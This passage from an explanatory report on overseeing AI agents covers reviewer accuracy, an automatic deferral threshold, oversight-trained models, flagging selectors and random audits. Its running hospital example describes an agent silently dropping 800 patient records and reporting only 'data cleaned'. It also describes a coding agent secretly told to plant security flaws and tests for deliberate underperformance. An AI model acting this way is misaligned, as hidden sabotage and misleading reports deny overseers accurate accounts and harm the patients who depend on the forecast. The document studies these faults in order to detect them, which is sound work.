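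Newer experiments with human reviewers suggest that what the assistant shows them strongly affects how well they judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, had people judge whether statements were factually correct. When the model's own judgement was right, showing people the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the model was wrong, the evidence did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Showing the model's verdict or explanation made people rely too much on the model, which helped when it was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong.

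People may also get the least help on the cases they most need to judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, and it was wrong on 76 of them. One form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but had no significant effect where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. An overseer who sends people only the difficult cases is therefore sending them the cases where the assistant's advice is worst.

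The most relevant experiment for agents is less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how people check the record of an agent's work across three studies. Participants using a standard display of steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. At the hospital, such an interface might save an hour of review but lead to the same verdict.

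All this favours showing the reviewer the original records before any verdict. For the forecast, the reviewer could see the command that dropped the patient records, the counts before and after, and a question about who the missing patients are.

### Deciding when to defer

An overseer must also decide how worrying an action has to be before the agent stops and defers. Overman and Bayati adjust this threshold automatically as results come in. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, needs a safe fallback for every situation, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weaker models score each action the agent might take. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of:

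usefulness − λ × penalty

After each action, the system records a loss, for example 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and adjusts its caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action.

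Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most:

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀) / η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_safe is a level at which the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ₀ is 0 and λ_safe is 3, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The proof assumes that the fallback never causes a loss and that the weaker models give every other action a score at least slightly different from the fallback's. It also assumes that the system learns the true loss after each action. The researchers show that the bound weakens only a little if this feedback arrives after a limited delay or contains random errors that average out.

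In the main experiment, a coding agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in about half of its most thorough patches. A weaker model reviewed each patch in ten calls, seeing only the patch and four randomly chosen files. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed patch on 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% without oversight. But the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% from always choosing the fallback. The weaker model probably couldn't tell good patches from bad ones very well, so the system kept the rate of flawed patches down mostly by choosing the fallback often.

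For the hospital agent, the fallback could be asking an analyst before removing any records. Suppose it doesn't ask, and nobody discovers that 500 beds is too few. The system records no loss and lowers λ, which makes the agent less likely to ask next time. The guarantee protects the hospital only against harm that somebody detects. It also limits only how often harm occurs, not how severe it is. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

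### Models trained for oversight

Most of the selectors and critics above are general-purpose models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, to train a model specifically to answer questions about another model. It would learn first from a large collection of experiments on the other model, then from oversight tasks with checkable answers, and finally from practice answering questions in ordinary language.

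The plan is to turn each question into a short program that changes something and measures the effect. To check whether a model deliberately underperforms on safety tests, the program would give it the same tasks with and without a label announcing a test, then have a judge model rate the skill of the answers from 0 to 10. A gap of more than 1.5 points would count as evidence. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the correct output to train on. That is true of the program's output, but the program may measure the wrong thing, or its judge may make mistakes.

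Such a program could give the hospital's agent a hundred invented datasets with missing dates and count how often it dropped the incomplete records without saying so. That would warn reviewers about the habit before they opened a real trajectory. But this is still a plan, and Transluce expects the details to change.

Developers are also starting to review sequences of actions, as OpenAI described in July 2026. This suits linked decisions better than checking each action alone.

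### Would a selector flag the deletion?

EBG would keep the command that dropped the 800 records, its result and the note "data cleaned". A good selector could turn them into a question in the form that Sun and colleagues use for their correct answers:

*The agent removed 800 of 10,000 records because they had no discharge date. This leaves those patients out of the average stay. The user should confirm whether they are similar to the others.*

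A reviewer could answer that with one phone call to the wards. But the selector has to treat "data cleaned" as a decision with consequences, and it might not, for two reasons. First, under FeedbackTrace's instructions to selectors, routine mechanics alone don't justify a question, and many analysts would call this deletion routine. Second, EBG links tasks only by order and explicit citation. If the agent opens the saved file in session 2 without mentioning session 1, EBG shows that one session followed the other but not that the average depends on the deletion.

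If the selector doesn't flag the deletion, even a skilled reviewer can't catch it. If the selector flags half of all serious faults and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 45%. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 50%. The hospital would not see the problem in its own statistics, because those would show the reviewer recognising 90% of flagged faults.

The hardest cases are especially likely to go unreviewed this way. A selector trained on past reviews learns which decisions reviewers objected to, so it will tend to pass over the kinds of faults that reviewers usually miss.

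### Random audits

To find out what a selector misses, an overseer has to review a random sample of the runs it did not flag. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs in a year. The selector flags 500, and reviewers confirm serious faults in 50 of them. Auditors then examine 300 of the other 9,500 runs and find such faults in three, or 1%. This suggests that the selector missed about 95 faulty runs and caught roughly a third of the total (50 of 145). Because the auditors found only three, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 280.

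When serious faults are rare, an overseer needs many audits to find even one. If a share f of the unflagged runs is faulty and an audit detects a fault with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is:

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

The table shows how many audits are needed for a 95% chance of finding one. A detection rate of 40% is close to the share of silent defects that people fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. Half an hour is typical of the root-cause studies.

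| Faulty share of unflagged runs | Audits needed if d = 100% | Audits needed if d = 40% | Hours at d = 40%, half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 | 37 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 | 374 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 | 3,744 |

If one run in a thousand is faulty, finding a single fault this way takes around two years of one person's working time. A clean result is also less reassuring if audits can miss faults. If 300 audits find nothing and each detects every fault, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of unflagged runs are faulty. If each detects only 40% of faults, that limit rises to about 2.5%, or nearly 240 of the 9,500 unflagged runs.

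Random audits are therefore a poor way to catch individual faults. They are useful for measuring the selector, because one discovery can reveal a class of faults that the selector misses. If an audit found the fault in the bed forecast, the hospital could search every past run for deleted records.

Overseers can reduce their work by auditing some kinds of run more heavily. Suppose 400 of the 9,500 unflagged runs removed data, which a program can detect. The overseer might audit 150 of those and 150 of the other 9,100. Each fault found in the first group then represents about three faulty runs, and each fault found in the second represents about 61. This gives a much better chance of finding biased deletions but a less precise estimate for everything else. The overseer still has to audit some runs from the second group to learn about risks that nobody has thought of yet.

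Planting known faults is a faster way to test a selector, because it can be run on a hundred of them in an afternoon. SilentSwap does this for code. But planted faults are limited to what their designers thought of, so they can't replace the random sample.

Auditors should review a mix of flagged and unflagged runs without knowing which are which, so that the flags don't influence them. For at least a few of these runs, someone also has to check the result against evidence from outside the trajectory, which for the bed forecast means tracing a sample of the 800 patients. An auditor who only rereads the log, and who regards dropping incomplete records as good practice, will approve the hospital's run and count it as evidence that the selector works.
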